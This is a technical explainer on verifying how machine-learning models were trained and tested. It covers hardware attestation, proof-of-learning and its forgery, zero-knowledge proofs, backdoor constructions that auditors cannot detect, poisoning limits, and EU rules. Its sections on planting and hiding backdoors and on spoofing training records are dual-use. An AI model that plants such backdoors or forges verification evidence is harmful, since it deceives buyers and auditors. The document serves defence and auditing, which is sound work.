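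### Laminator

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) presents the first framework that uses hardware to attest such properties of machine-learning models. It runs ordinary Python programs inside SGX, an Intel technology that isolates part of a computer's memory. A short script hashes the data while loading it, then trains or tests the model and hashes the result. Different scripts produce evidence about a dataset's makeup, a model's training, its accuracy or fairness, and its individual predictions.

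Someone has to inspect each script, and the verifier needs a list of the scripts approved for each claim. Otherwise a supplier could write a script that reports a score of 92% for any model, and the hardware would produce a valid signature for that result.

Producing the attestation takes very little time compared with training. The largest model, an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters, took almost 11 hours to train, and the attestation added 1.4 seconds. The highest training overhead was 0.32%, on a model that took seconds to train.

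Attesting each prediction separately added between 39% and almost 4,000% to its running time, because a hardware signature takes about 30 milliseconds, which is longer than some of the predictions themselves. A supplier can reduce this overhead by using the hardware to attest an ordinary signing key once and then signing each prediction with that key. Going by the paper's timings, that still adds 17% to 117%.

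Laminator uses only the computer's main processor and reads the input files into memory. Large language models need graphics processors (GPUs), and their datasets often don't fit in memory.

### PAL\*M, from request to check

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to large generative models. The system runs in a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete virtual computer inside the isolated area. The prototype used an Intel Xeon processor with TDX, Intel's technology for such machines, and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which can also isolate its work and sign reports.

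Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on a rented machine of this kind, and a regulator checks the evidence a month later:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its software. The virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted channel.
2. The hospital requests an operation, here fine-tuning, and supplies a challenge, the original model, the records and the settings.
3. The rented machine saves all this to disk. Its owner could tamper with the disk, so the program hashes each input only as it enters protected memory.
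4. The program fine-tunes the model, then hashes the result. The GPU supplies a signed report on its own firmware and settings.
5. The program puts the name of the operation, the challenge and all the hashes into a report. The processor adds the hash of the virtual machine's software, and an isolated Intel component signs the whole report.
6. The hospital passes the signed report to the regulator.
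7. The regulator checks the signature and the challenge, compares the software and GPU details with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and checks that the hashes belong to the expected dataset and model.

The regulator never sees a patient record. If the machine's owner had secretly assigned an ordinary GPU to the job, the GPU's report would be missing and the check in step 7 would fail.

The regulator was not present to send a random challenge, so the hospital uses a timestamp. For single answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend that verifiers publish random numbers that expire. Otherwise a supplier could run the model many times and submit only the answer it liked best.

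### Hashing records in any order

If the dataset fits in protected memory, the program can hash it once. If it stays on disk, the program has to hash each record as it uses it, because the machine's owner could otherwise supply a clean file for hashing and a poisoned one for training. Training usually reads records in random order. The chained hashes of an append-only log would give a different result for each order, so the regulator would have no known value to compare the result with.

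A *multiset hash* gives the same result in any order. PAL\*M turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and records A, B and C become 12, 47 and 83:

| Reading order | After one record | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 12 × 47 = 564, remainder 59 | 59 × 83 = 4,897, remainder **49** |
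| C, A, B | 83 | 83 × 12 = 996, remainder 87 | 87 × 47 = 4,089, remainder **49** |

If someone replaces C with a record that becomes 26, the result is 19, and the regulator knows that the data changed.

The machine's owner could also deliver C when the program requests record 2, and B when it requests record 3. The program would still read the same three records, but the owner would have chosen their order, which can affect how a model treats different groups of people. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the position the program requested. Hashing C with position 2 gives a different number from hashing it with position 3, so swapping the records changes the final result.

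Adding up small numbers would also give the same result in any order, but it would be insecure. If records A, B and C become 12, 47 and 83, the sum is 142. An attacker who wants to replace C needs a poisoned record that also becomes 83. Adding a space or comma to the poisoned record gives it a new number, so about 100 attempts would usually be enough. Somewhat longer numbers do not fully solve this. With thousands of records, the attacker can prepare several versions of each and search for a combination with the right sum, which is much easier than matching one long hash.

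The example with 101 is just as weak, since only 100 results are possible. PAL\*M uses a prime of 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Its security depends on the *discrete logarithm* problem, which no known method can practically solve at that size on an ordinary computer. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve it.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once. For a job that reads only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a hash tree. If the hospital has already published an ordinary hash of its data, PAL\*M can also attest that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash came from the same records. At the measured 3.65 milliseconds per record, that attestation would take about three minutes for 50,000 records.

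### What PAL\*M costs

The paper reports an overhead of under 11% for common operations. It calculates most of its percentages as a share of the total time, including attestation. A supplier would more likely want to know how much longer a job takes with attestation than without it, so the table shows that increase, calculated from the paper's timings.

| Operation | Data in protected memory | Data read from disk |
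|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning three models (3.8 to 8 billion) | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.1% |
| Testing the same models on MMLU | 0.9–2.6% | 8–13% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.4% | 60% |
| Counting an attribute in a dataset | 0.02% | 74% |

A chat of 50 prompts took 4% to 13% longer. A single answer from Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, because the program has to hash the entire model first. Two common operations slightly exceed the headline figure, at 11.2% and 11.4%, even by the paper's own way of counting.

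The multiset hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record for any job. This hardly matters when fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but it matters much more when counting an attribute, which takes under four milliseconds. A version based on elliptic curves cut the hashing overhead by 47% in one test. A dataset also needs to be prepared only once, since later jobs can reuse the evidence.

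Both sides of the comparison ran with TDX on, so the result doesn't include any slowdown from TDX's isolation. The tests used a single GPU, and training across many machines is future work. This method therefore can't yet be used to pretrain a leading commercial model, though it would suit the hospital's fine-tuning job.

### What the formal check covered

Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled PAL\*M's protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for every way an attacker could break a protocol. They assumed an attacker who controls the network, the disk and the software that runs the virtual machine. Tamarin confirmed that such an attacker cannot change the inputs or outputs, forge or reuse a report, or swap the software without the verifier noticing, and that confidential outputs stay secret.

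Tamarin checked a description of the protocol, not the Python code or the chips. That description treats the processor and GPU as one trusted unit, and tools like Tamarin assume that hashes and signatures work perfectly.

The threat model excludes *side-channel attacks*, in which someone works out secret keys from indirect signs such as timing or power use. It also excludes *physical attacks*, in which someone tampers with the machine, for example by tapping the connection between processor and memory or swapping the GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite published attacks of both kinds on this type of hardware.

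The physical attacks are a serious gap when the prover owns the machine, because the prover then has both the time and a motive to carry them out. Someone who extracted the signing key could sign reports about training that never happened. A supplier can make its evidence more convincing by running the job at a cloud company that gains nothing from a false report.

### Replaying the training record

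Verifiers who don't want to rely on special hardware can check the training itself. Repeating the whole run takes a lot of computation, and honest runs on the same data end in different weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a check that takes less computation. During training, the prover saves *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at regular intervals, and records which data it used between them. The verifier starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts if the result is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the saved one. Hardware adds small random differences, so $\delta$ cannot be zero.

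The original aim was to prove that someone had done the work of training a model. A forgery, or *spoof*, is a record that passes the check but took less computation to produce than honest training.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes how the tolerance makes forgery possible. The forger has the finished weights and invents a series of checkpoints $\hat{W}_t$ that lead to them in very small steps. It then alters training examples until training on them barely moves the weights. If $U(\hat{W}_t, \hat{X})$ is the result of training from checkpoint $\hat{W}_t$ on the altered data $\hat{X}$, and $d$ measures distance,

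$$d\big(\hat{W}_{t+1}, U(\hat{W}_t, \hat{X})\big) \le d\big(\hat{W}_{t+1}, \hat{W}_t\big) + d\big(\hat{W}_t, U(\hat{W}_t, \hat{X})\big) < \delta.$$

Suppose the model is a single number, the finished value is 10 and the tolerance is 1. The forger writes down 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 10. The verifier repeats the step from 3, gets about 3, and accepts because the recorded 3.5 is within the tolerance. Every step passes, although training on the altered data would never get from 0 to 10.

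Forged training records are a worse problem for data security than for ownership disputes, because a supplier could present a record showing harmless-looking data for a model it trained on something else.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adapts proof-of-learning into *proof-of-training-data*, in which the prover gives the verifier the full record of the training run, including the data, its order and the checkpoints. The verifier looks for unusual jumps in the model's error or in the size of the weight changes, then reruns a small selection of training segments. The paper reports that its methods together address all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then.

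*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) has the verifier search for data that could have produced the recorded checkpoints. The best match should resemble real data of the expected kind if the record is genuine, and look strange if it is fabricated. The verifier therefore needs to know what real data looks like, which is easier for photographs of animals than for a mixed web corpus.

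Two schemes restrict the prover more tightly. In *OVIG* (2026), the public description of the task fixes the order of the data before training starts, so the prover cannot invent convenient examples afterwards. Verifiers choose which intervals to replay only after the prover publishes the root of a hash tree over its checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (2026) links every training step into a record, which the verifier spot-checks at random. It also limits the length of the training program, because a prover could otherwise hide information in the program instead of the data. The paper includes a proof that the scheme is sound under its assumptions.

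Random checks are much better at catching widespread forgery than at catching a small change. Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier replays 20 chosen at random. If the prover forged 300 intervals, the verifier has about a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. If the prover put poisoned data into only one interval, the chance of catching it is 2%.

Replay can also compromise privacy. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* assumes that the verifier receives the full record, which a hospital would be unlikely to allow, and acknowledges that practical use needs confidential versions. The verifier could replay the segments inside trusted hardware, but would then have to trust the hardware again.

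### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a computation gave the stated result without revealing the secret inputs. The prover first publishes a *commitment*, which fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The prover then expresses each training step as equations between whole numbers, using tables of permitted values for functions that are hard to express this way, such as exponentials.

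The verifier doesn't repeat the arithmetic. It relies on the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most $n$, can have the same value at no more than $n$ points. If the prover claims that two polynomials are equal and the verifier tests them at one random point out of about $2^{254}$, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

$$\frac{n}{2^{254}}.$$

A complete proof combines many such tests. It is fast to check, but it has to cover the prediction, the computation of the adjustments and the change to the weights at every step, so the work of producing it grows with the length of the run.

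*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of earlier systems. The largest model in the comparison is VGG-11, an image model with 10.1 million parameters. One of the systems, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for it. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days.

Proofs of fine-tuning have been produced for much larger models. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used LoRA, so the proof had to cover changes to only a small set of added weights. Proving one training step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds on a single GPU, plus 156 to 554 seconds to make the commitments. Checking the proof took under four seconds.

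For the smallest of those models, one pass over the hospital's 50,000 records would take

$$50{,}000 \times (122 + 156) \text{ seconds} \approx 161 \text{ days}.$$

The contractor's 2,000 drafts alone would take 6.4 days, or about 19 days with the slowest 13-billion-parameter model. Judging by these times, which are extrapolated from single steps, 13 billion parameters appears to be roughly the practical limit for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Training all the weights from scratch has been demonstrated only up to about 10 million parameters, and a full run of that size would be impractical for most purposes.

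*zkLLMPoT* describes a way to prove a model's test score, although its title refers to "proof of training for large language models". The supplier commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the supplier proves how well the committed model did on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the supplier can't adjust the model to suit the questions.

Liang and colleagues estimate that one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text would take 131 seconds. At that rate, proving a score on 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours if each question fitted in one such text. The estimate is the sum of separate measurements of the parts, run on made-up numbers, so the complete proof could take longer. The method is promising for proving the supplier's score statement, but it provides no evidence about the training data.

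*ZKPROV* (2025) also avoids proving every training step. It links a fine-tuned model's answer to the committed description of a dataset, and proves that the committed weight changes lead from the original model to the fine-tuned one. This is weaker than showing that training on the dataset caused those changes.

### Proving what a dataset contains without showing it

A hospital may want to prove that 52% of its training records are from women without releasing the records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one approach, ZkAudit, in which the model's supplier cryptographically commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request further calculations and receive the results with proofs that they are correct.

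Duddu, Das and colleagues compared two other methods in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023). In the more efficient one, the verifier examines only the model. It trains about 1,000 small models on sets of its own data containing different shares of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from a model's first layer of weights.

This worked well for extreme proportions but badly for those in between. The researchers set the classifier to accept no more than 5% of models that did not meet the requirement. On census data, it then recognised every model trained on data with no women or only women, but just 13% of those trained on data with 40% to 60% women. A dishonest prover could also fool the classifier by slightly altering the model's first layer, and for one dataset this attack succeeded every time. Training the classifier on altered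 models reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 35%, depending on the dataset and the required share.

The more reliable method uses *secret sharing*. The prover splits each value into two random-looking numbers and gives one to each of two independent servers. Suppose three patients have the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means a woman, and all sums keep only the last three digits:

| Patient | Value | Server 1 | Server 2 |
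|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 734 | 267 |
| Second | 0 | 120 | 880 |
| Third | 1 | 585 | 416 |
| Total | 2 | 439 | 563 |

Neither server can tell from its own column which patients are women. Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. Adding the two totals gives 439 + 563 = 1,002, which leaves 2, so two of the three patients are women.

Counting takes few resources, but it does not show that the model learned from these records, so the servers also have to train the model on the shares. Training quite small models took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic. The method made no errors in the tests, which assumed that the servers follow the procedure and don't combine their columns. The researchers suggest using the classifier first and the servers only for appeals or spot checks.

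Trusted hardware can do the same job with much less overhead. In the Laminator tests, counting the people in a dataset by sex or race and attesting the result added 0.4% to 2.1% to the running time. The verifier sees the proportion and the dataset's hash, and can check whether the training report contains the same hash. Trusted hardware is therefore the obvious choice for a hospital that accepts such evidence.

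### Atlas and the whole pipeline

A report on one training job leaves open where its inputs came from. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that links the evidence from every stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model. At each stage, a program called the attestation client does four things:

1. It hashes every file that enters and checks it against earlier records.
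2. It runs the work in a confidential virtual machine and notes the software and settings.
3. It hashes every file that comes out and signs a record of the whole stage.
4. It includes in that record the hashes of the records for its inputs, then sends the record to a public append-only log.

Suppose the hospital removes patients' names, fine-tunes a model, tests it and installs it. The record for the installed model leads back to the test, then to the fine-tuning, and then to the removal of names. If someone skipped the test or trained on a different file, a link would be missing or a hash would not match. The verifier checks the signatures and file hashes, then checks the hardware reports, and then follows the chain back as far as its own rules require.

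Atlas is built largely from existing parts, including C2PA's signed manifests and Sigstore's log software. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, and most of the added time went to creating the manifests. The researchers describe these measurements as preliminary.

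Atlas's hardware evidence does not cover the GPU, where most of a large model's training happens. Chantasantitam and colleagues also point out that Atlas hashes whole files, so someone could change a file on disk after the check but before a training job reads a record from it. PAL\*M covers both gaps for a single job, and its reports could serve as links in an Atlas chain. Atlas assumes that whoever runs the log is honest and, like PAL\*M, treats physical and side-channel attacks as out of scope.

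The hospital's chain would still begin with ordinary signatures, because its contractor corrects drafts on office computers and no trusted hardware monitors that work. Hardware evidence can start only when the drafts enter the first protected machine.

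## Judging what an attestation proves

Every signature and hash in an attestation can be correct even if the model is unsafe. Suppose a clinic is thinking of buying model M, and the supplier has signed statements that it trained M on dataset D, that M scores 92% on test set T, and that it used no data known to be compromised. The clinic has to work out how much each statement proves.

### What each statement covers

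| | Training statement | Score statement | Clean-data statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone measure? | The files that went into the training job and came out | The share of answers that the grading program accepted | Nothing, unless the supplier lists its checks |
| Who measured it? | The supplier, or hardware that signs a report | The supplier or an outside tester | The supplier |
| When? | During training | Perhaps before the last change to M | Up to the day of signing |
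| On which files? | D, the training program, its settings and the starting weights | M, the questions, the answer key and the grading program | D, and perhaps the data behind the starting weights |
| What did it leave out? | How D came about, and who made the starting weights | Other attempts, leaked questions, rare inputs | Poison that nobody looked for |

If the supplier made M by fine-tuning an existing model, the training statement covers only the fine-tuning, not the original model's training. A backdoor in the original model could pass into M, and every hash would still match.

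Even with a hardware report, the clinic has to ask where the hash of the approved training program came from. If it came from the supplier and nobody else has read that program, the clinic is still relying on the supplier's word.

### Valid attestations that mislead

If D contained poison when the supplier hashed it, every later check will pass. The clinic should ask where each part of D came from and how well the supplier's filters work. Suppose the supplier mixes 300 known poisoned records into a copy of D, and its filter catches them all. A filter that caught only 99% of such poison would manage this about 5% of the time, since

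$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

That is decent evidence about this kind of poison, but not about other kinds. Phantom Transfer got past every filter its inventors tried.

If the test has leaked, a score can be correct and still be a poor guide to how M will do on new questions. The best remedy is a fresh test, with questions that an outside tester writes or reveals only after the supplier has given the clinic the hash of M, so the supplier cannot train M on them.

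A test that omits the trigger is harder to fix. If M answers 1,000 ordinary questions without misbehaving, the clinic can be 95% confident that M misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of questions like those. But an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary questions don't contain. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. Access to the weights and activations would help an auditor more than extra questions would.

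The supplier can also report only its best result. Suppose M's true accuracy is 90%, and the supplier tests it on 20 different sets of 1,000 questions. As with choosing the best of 20 versions of a model, the highest score will average about 91.8%. The supplier can then call the highest-scoring set T and sign a true statement that M scores 92% on it. Hardware would not prevent this, because in the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the party that requests a job also passes the evidence to the verifier. The supplier could therefore withhold the other 19 valid reports. To prevent this, the supplier could enter each test in an outside log, with a running number, before the test starts. The clinic would then ask for every score in the log.

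Finally, the supplier may fine-tune M after signing. If the clinic downloads M, it can compare hashes, but it has to hash everything the system loads. A LoRA adapter in a separate file or a new system prompt can change the model's behaviour without changing the hash of the main weights. If M runs on the supplier's servers, the clinic needs a hardware report or a cryptographic proof that ties the answers it receives to the signed version. The NSA considers new verification and validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model.

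### Undetectable backdoors

These remedies assume that a thorough enough search would find the fault. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this is not always true if the trainer is dishonest. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their application, such as altering the final digits of the amount requested.

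In one construction, the company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision and approves the loan. Only the company has the private key, so nobody else can produce an application that passes the check.

This method works for any model and assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered and original models give different answers, so accuracy tests give the same result for both. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but still could not trigger it without the key.

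The other construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor with *white-box* access. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, such an auditor sees every weight and the training data, while a *black-box* auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. The proof covers a simple kind of model that decides by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right).$$

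Training sets only the $w_i$. The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers that stay fixed. The company picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an application then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x + k) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big).$$

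If the sum was −0.4 (refuse), it becomes about +0.4 (approve). To anyone without $k$, the $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing them from random numbers is as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. So no practical test, existing or future, can reliably detect the backdoor in a finished model of this kind.

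The company can use the exact data and training algorithm that the bank specified and tamper only with the random numbers. The training statement would still be true, and a proof that the algorithm ran correctly could still be valid. The bank could prevent this by supplying the random numbers, or the two sides could choose them together. For example, the company sends a hash that commits it to a secret number, the bank announces its own number, the company reveals the secret, and the training program starts its random number generator from the sum. Neither side can control the result as long as the numbers are long enough that nobody can guess the secret from its hash.

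Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit. Checking the training works if the bank knows exactly which program it wants and is buying only computing power. If the bank is also paying for expertise, the company writes the training program and may have other places to hide a backdoor.

Further training may not help either, since most natural versions of the signature check survive it. Another defence is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This provably blocks small changes like the ones the company sells, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

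### Later work on undetectable backdoors

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, with the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the company's own. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the company no special power.

Their own construction does give the trainer such power, and it works in networks with many layers. The trainer can turn any input into a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which could produce false matches in a system that compares images. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart. However, the first layer must be fixed, random and compress the input, and the later layers must neither shrink nor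 stretch differences too much. The trainer alters only the randomness of the first layer, so choosing random numbers jointly should help here too.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) bring the idea closer to models used in practice by extending it to already trained image classifiers. The evidence is weaker for language models. One construction relies on program scrambling that is still impractical, and another puts cryptography into the weights but does not fully hide the backdoor from an auditor who reads them. The clinic therefore can't conclude that M could contain a provably undetectable backdoor, but it also has no proof that an audit would find a backdoor.

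### Why poisoned data is different

Someone who can only poison D has much less freedom than someone who trains M. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what poisoning can do. Call the rule that separates triggers from other inputs the *trigger rule*:

1. The attacker puts a set $S$ of examples into the training data. Their labels show which inputs should set off the backdoor.
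2. Training succeeds if the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs.
3. In that case, training has learned the trigger rule from the labelled examples.
4. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

In symbols, let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the planted behaviour on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. The defender's copy of the rule is

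$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x),$$

and it is wrong no more often than the attacker's own backdoor. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and neither side did better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

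This is good news for defenders, but the proof assumes that they already have labelled examples of triggers, which a real defender usually lacks at first. Kaneko also tried getting the examples with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger had one or two strings, but most runs failed when it had ten. The tool was also given the planted response to look for.

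The proof is about recovering a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key. Within those limits, it gives the clinic a reason to ask who trained M as well as what was in D. If the clinic trusts the trainer but not the data, screening and testing have a reasonable chance of working. If it does not trust the trainer, it needs evidence about the training run, or a different trainer.

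### What "known" leaves open

The supplier's clean-data statement follows the 2025 joint guidance, which does not define "known". The supplier may mean known to the person who signed, known to anyone in the company, or publicly reported. The guidance also sets no minimum search, so a supplier that checked nothing can sign more easily than one whose thorough screening found something suspicious.

The guidance goes further for those who compile datasets, who should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet for a web-scale dataset, and the guidance itself describes filtering as a best-effort task with no settled method. More usefully, it suggests that suppliers attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the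 methods work.

The clinic could therefore ask for a statement like this: "Between 1 and 20 March we ran these four filters on the dataset with this hash. They caught the following shares of the poison we planted. We removed 212 records, listed in the attached file. By 20 March, neither our staff nor the public sources named here had reported any other compromise. We will tell you within five days if that changes." An auditor could check nearly all of this. The statement should also cover the training data for any model that M was built from, since the guidance advises tracking training data back through all of those models.

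### Duties under EU law

The joint guidance is advice. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, but the ones that matter most here do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Articles 10 and 15 now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include judging people's creditworthiness;
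- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the laws in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A buyer in 2026 therefore has to obtain most of this evidence by contract.

According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of training, validation and test data, and look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out that qualification, but only the article is binding. Article 10 does not mention hashes, signatures, poisoning or test-set leakage, though a regulator could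 still argue that a leaked test set is unsuitable for its purpose.

Article 15 is more specific about attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists two duties relevant to the supplier's statements: providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and take measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but those words do not fit the dishonest company in the loan example, because a provider that plants its own backdoor is not a third party.

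Under the 2026 amendment, the law deems a system to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on digital products, so a provider may not have to demonstrate compliance with the article directly. A buyer should ask which route the provider took, because the evidence may include little about training data.

The amended Act also helps buyers who build on someone else's model. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. If another firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly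 stating in advance that its system is not for high-risk use.

### Standards and advice

| Text | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from the dates above |
| NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53 | US federal agencies; advice for others |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; voluntary |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Nobody; it supplies definitions |
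| 2025 joint guidance | Nobody; advice |
| European standard EN 304 223 | Those who claim to meet it or have agreed to by contract |
| British code of practice on AI security | Nobody; voluntary |

NSA and its partners refer readers to SP 800-53 for general cybersecurity and to the Risk Management Framework for regular risk assessments. SP 800-53, which covers matters such as access control and logging, was not written specifically for AI. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting it to AI systems through *overlays*, which select and adjust its controls for a particular use.

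The European standards body ETSI set out its baseline in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI (2026) says the baseline covers a system's whole life cycle and names data poisoning among the risks. The industry group techUK says in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the baseline builds on the British code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies. The European and British baselines therefore overlap, so a supplier that cites both has not necessarily passed two independent checks.

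Meeting EN 304 223 does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. A provider is legally presumed to comply only if it meets *harmonised standards*, which the EU has formally recognised for that purpose. A buyer should ask which clauses the supplier claims to meet and for the evidence behind each, since a supplier can meet a baseline standard without anyone having tested the model it is selling.

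### A verifier's checklist

1. Hash every file the system loads, including adapters and system prompts, and compare the results with the signed list.
2. Check that the signing key was valid on the date of the signature, using a log that the supplier does not control.
3. Get the hashes of approved programs from an independent source, and find out who has read those programs.
4. Trace M back through every earlier model to the first pretraining run. Mark each stage that has no evidence.
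5. Ask who wrote the training program and who chose its random numbers.
6. Ask which checks the supplier ran on D, when, and how much planted poison they caught.
7. Ask who had access to T and when. Have an outsider test M on new questions after the supplier has fixed M's hash.
8. Ask for the results of every test run, including abandoned ones.
9. For important uses, have an auditor examine the weights and activations as well as the answers.
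10. Ask how the supplier will report changes and newly discovered faults, and how quickly.

The clinic will rarely get good answers to all ten questions. If it lacks evidence about M's ancestry, for example, it could still use M to draft letters that a doctor reads, but it should not let M change prescriptions unsupervised.

### Withdrawing and reissuing an attestation

A supplier should withdraw a statement that turns out to be false or seriously misleading. If the statement is still true of an old version but the system has changed, the supplier should issue a new statement.

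| Event | What the supplier should do |
|---|---|
| Someone steals the signing key | Withdraw every statement that an outside log cannot date to before the theft |
| Poison turns up in D | Withdraw the clean-data statement and warn buyers, though the training statement is still true |
| Questions from T turn up in D | Withdraw the score and test M on new questions |
| The answer key contains errors | Grade again and issue a corrected score |
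| M, an adapter or the system prompt changes | Repeat the tests and sign statements about the new version |
| Researchers break the hardware that signed a report | Withdraw the report unless other evidence supports it |
| A patient's record is deleted from D | Sign the new version of D, but keep the old hash in the training statement, because M learned from the old version |

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has similar rules for official certificates, which last at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

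A private contract could borrow wording from the 2026 amendment, which lets the EU's AI Office accept a company's binding promises and close a case, then reopen it if the facts have materially changed, the company breaks its promises, or the decision relied on "incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". The word "misleading" matters most for attestations, because it would cover a supplier that reported only the best of 20 true scores.

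Withdrawing a statement works only if buyers hear about it. The supplier should publish a signed list of withdrawn statements, with the reason and the date from which each one became unreliable. It should also keep the original statements in the log so that investigators can see who relied on them. The clinic's software should check the list every time it loads M. If the list is missing or out of date, the software should alert a person, because an attacker could block the update to keep the clinic using a bad model.
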